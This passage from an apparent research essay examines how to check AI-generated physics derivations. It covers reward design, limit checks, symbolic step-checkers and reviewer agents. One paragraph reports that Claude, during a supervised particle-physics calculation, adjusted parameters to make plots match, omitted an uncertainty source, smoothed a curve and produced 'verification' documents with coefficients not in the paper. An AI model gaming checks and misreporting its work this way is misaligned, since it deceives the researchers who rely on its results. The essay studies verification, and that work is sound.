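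Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.0% on PhysReason, a set of physics problems, before training. It scored 32.8% after training with a reward for correct final answers, and 45.3% when they added their tests of the solution. Part of the gain may come from the worked solutions used at the start of training, which the researchers had reorganised for the version with tests. They kept the final-answer reward because it catches errors that the tests miss. Their false-positive rate covers the whole training run, so it does not show whether $b$ rose during training.

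The result in *Physics-R1* was less favourable. The paper compared training that rewarded only correct answers with training that also gave partial credit for format, consistent dimensions, well-formed expressions and respect for conservation laws. The version without partial credit scored 8.9 points higher on PhysReason, 4.9 and 6.4 points higher on two olympiad sets, and 0.7 points lower on a fourth. Yang's explanation is that partial credit mostly changes the ranking among wrong answers, so the model learns the form of a good answer instead of the physics.

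However, the comparison used one training run for each version. Three runs with the plain reward had a standard deviation of 6.4 points on PhysReason, so the 8.9-point difference there could be largely due to chance. The experiment also did not separate the four kinds of partial credit, so the format term could be responsible for the difference rather than the physical checks.

Some designers give little credit for passing a check alone. The reward in *SymbolicLM* (2026), which trains models to find formulas, is zero if an expression has inconsistent dimensions. An expression that passes is then scored on other measures, including its fit to numerical data. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) scores programs by their accuracy on hidden test cases and, where possible, multiplies the score by a factor for how well the solution satisfies the governing equation. If some of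 the hidden cases lie in the crossover, an interpolation loses reward there. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) proposes a similar multiplier for modelling tasks. It also warns that checking whether a value lies in a plausible range can fail to catch an answer that is consistent but physically inadmissible.

In *CMPhysBench*, a set of 520 questions on condensed matter physics, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) go further and suggest that a model test units, conservation laws and limits as it generates a derivation. The model would also use algebra and numerical software to propose, check and revise. They offer this as a direction for future work and do not test it. If the argument above is right, the limit tests would remove the errors they can detect but leave the wrong answers that share the correct limits. The numerical software could catch those, but only if the model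 used it to compute a value inside the crossover.

### A supervised calculation in particle physics

A research project from December 2025 shows the value and limits of standard checks. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation for two weeks, using only text prompts. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. With three outgoing particles, the C-parameter can't exceed 3/4, so the simplest prediction drops abruptly to zero there. The next approximation becomes infinite just above that point. Schwartz wanted a formula that adds up the largest terms from every order of approximation and gives a smooth curve.

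The central formula combines separate factors for the initial collision, for each of three jets of particles, and for low-energy radiation. Claude had taken the jet factor from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz recalls that the formula "looked good and was natural". He did not notice the mistake at first, and then needed hours to confirm it. All the later results depended on this formula. Once Schwartz told Claude to derive a new jet function from first principles, it corrected the formula and recalculated the rest. The final article, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), explains that the usual jet function is unsuitable because it measures a jet's total invariant mass, whereas the C-parameter depends here only on momentum perpendicular to the plane of the three jets.

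Schwartz does not list the checks that the wrong formula had passed, so it is an example of an imported formula but may not be a shared-limit wrong answer. Two smaller mistakes are closer to shared-limit wrong answers. In one, Claude simplified a formula to a known expression times a suppression factor. When the factor is 1, the product equals the known expression, whether or not the formula is right elsewhere. In the other, Claude claimed that low-energy radiation raises the C-parameter in proportion to its energy, but the increase is quadratic in the momentum perpendicular to the plane. Both expressions vanish when there is no radiation, so that limit cannot distinguish them.

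The standard cross-checks were still worth running. One tests whether the result is independent of an arbitrary energy scale in the calculation. Another, the stronger kind of limit check, expands the full formula in powers of the coupling strength and compares it with terms already known from direct calculation. According to Schwartz, each cross-check exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude took about five minutes for each, whereas a student who did not know the method might have needed two weeks. But Schwartz had to specify which checks to run.

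In the same project, Claude also adjusted results until a check passed. An early comparison between theory and simulation looked excellent, but Schwartz later discovered that Claude had been changing parameters to make plots match instead of finding the errors. For another plot, it left out one source of uncertainty because the variations seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. Agreement produced this way is not evidence that the formula is correct. When Schwartz asked for proof that the formulas had the right expansion, Claude produced "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper.

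One calculation is not enough to estimate $b$, and Anthropic has released stronger models since then. Schwartz also chose a problem whose physics was already understood in principle, so the mistakes were easier to recognise than they would be in less familiar work.

### Choosing the next check

Suppose a formula has passed its limit checks, but $b$ was close to 1, which leaves a 20% chance that the formula is wrong. The next check should be one that a formula with correct limits can still fail.

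| Next check | What it requires | Errors that can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| One value in the crossover | Solving the original equations numerically at one point | A curve that crosses the correct one there, or wrong equations |
| Symbolic check of the steps | A written derivation and algebra software | A wrong assumption followed by correct algebra |
| Second derivation | Another method, and often as much work as the first | A mistake common to both |
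| Another model's review | One more prompt | Anything the reviewer finds plausible |

If someone can solve the original equations numerically, computing one value in the crossover is usually the best further check. If this check missed 5% of the remaining errors, passing it would raise the probability that the formula is correct from 80% to 99%. The computation takes one line of code for the gapped waves but a Monte Carlo simulation for the polaron, where another check may take less work.

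Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, explain why a numerical failure is stronger evidence than a numerical pass. One AI agent, the Creator, writes a model of how a material such as rubber or skin responds to stretching. Another, the Inspector, reads the code and looks for violations of nine physical constraints. For example, the stored energy must be zero in the undeformed material and must not change when the material rotates. Separate numerical programs then test the constraints at many sample deformations and rotations. A violation is conclusive because it is a counterexample, while a pass means only that the programs found none. The true share of valid models may therefore be lower than reported.

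Tacke and colleagues argue that their programs are nevertheless unlikely to miss a violation, because the functions are smooth and a violation usually extends over a region rather than a single point. For the same reason, checking one value in the crossover is an effective way to catch a wrong interpolation, which is typically off over a wide range of the control parameter.

The study also shows that a model can satisfy all the constraints and still fit measurements poorly, so its accuracy has to be checked against measured values. One model of brain tissue met every constraint but had an $R^2$ of only 0.45 under tension, where 1 is a perfect fit. It did much better in shear, with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

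**Checking the steps.** In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a symbolic checker on TPBench, a set of theoretical physics problems by Chung and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 50 solutions to each problem. A checking agent built on the same model divided each distinct solution into about eight steps and wrote a short program for 83% of the steps using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. The highest-scoring solution became the final answer. The table gives the share of problems solved.

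| Way of choosing an answer | Second-hardest level, 14 problems | Hardest level, 11 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| The model grades its own solutions | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| SymPy checker | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| At least one of the 50 correct | 85.7% | 63.6% |

On the hardest problems, the checker solved six of the seven that had any correct solution, two more than choosing the most common answer did. At the easier level, it solved one fewer than that method. The samples are small and the model dates from 2025, but the result suggests that checking steps helps when most solutions are wrong.

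The checker is good at finding calculation errors. In one problem, it recomputed an integral and found that the solution was off by a factor of the distribution's width. But Gao and colleagues list approximations and limits as only partly verifiable. In 31% of problems, different answers tied for the best score, so at least one of the top-scoring answers in each of those problems was wrong. Such a checker would also have difficulty catching the early-averaging mistake in the Landau–Zener problem, where only the first line is wrong.

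**Deriving the formula again.** A second derivation is less useful the more likely it is to repeat a mistake in the first. Suppose each derivation is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are independent. Both are then wrong 4% of the time. Even if they always gave the same wrong formula in those cases, agreement would raise the probability of a correct answer from 80% to 94%. If the second derivation repeats every mistake in the first, the probability stays at 80% when they agree.

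A different method is therefore more useful than another attempt by the same model, and even a different model may not be independent enough. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations and took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found a few cases where all three had missed terms. The models did also catch each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral.

Asking a model to review solutions takes the least effort but gives the least consistent results. On the hardest TPBench problems, letting Gemini 2.5 Pro grade its own solutions worked no better than picking one at random. With the older Gemini 2.0 Flash on an easier level, self-grading scored 18.2%, against 52.5% for a random pick.

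The Inspector of Tacke and colleagues did better because it had a specific list of constraints to check. It raised the share of valid models from 90% to 95% when both agents were Claude Opus 4.7, and from 47% to 60% when both were Kimi K2.5. If the Inspector had only filtered models and never rejected a good one, these gains would correspond to $b\approx0.47$ and $b\approx0.59$. The comparison is rough because the Creator also rewrote models after an objection. The review added about 25 cents per run with Opus and about one cent with Kimi.

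A reviewer's objection is not conclusive, unlike a numerical counterexample. Of the models that the Opus Inspector rejected, 97% satisfied the constraints, so it is sensible to test an objection numerically before changing the formula. When Tacke and colleagues let the Inspector run the numerical programs itself, the share of valid models from Kimi rose to 83%. The share from Opus was 93%, slightly lower than without the programs, partly because Opus was sometimes wrongly confident and did not run the relevant test.
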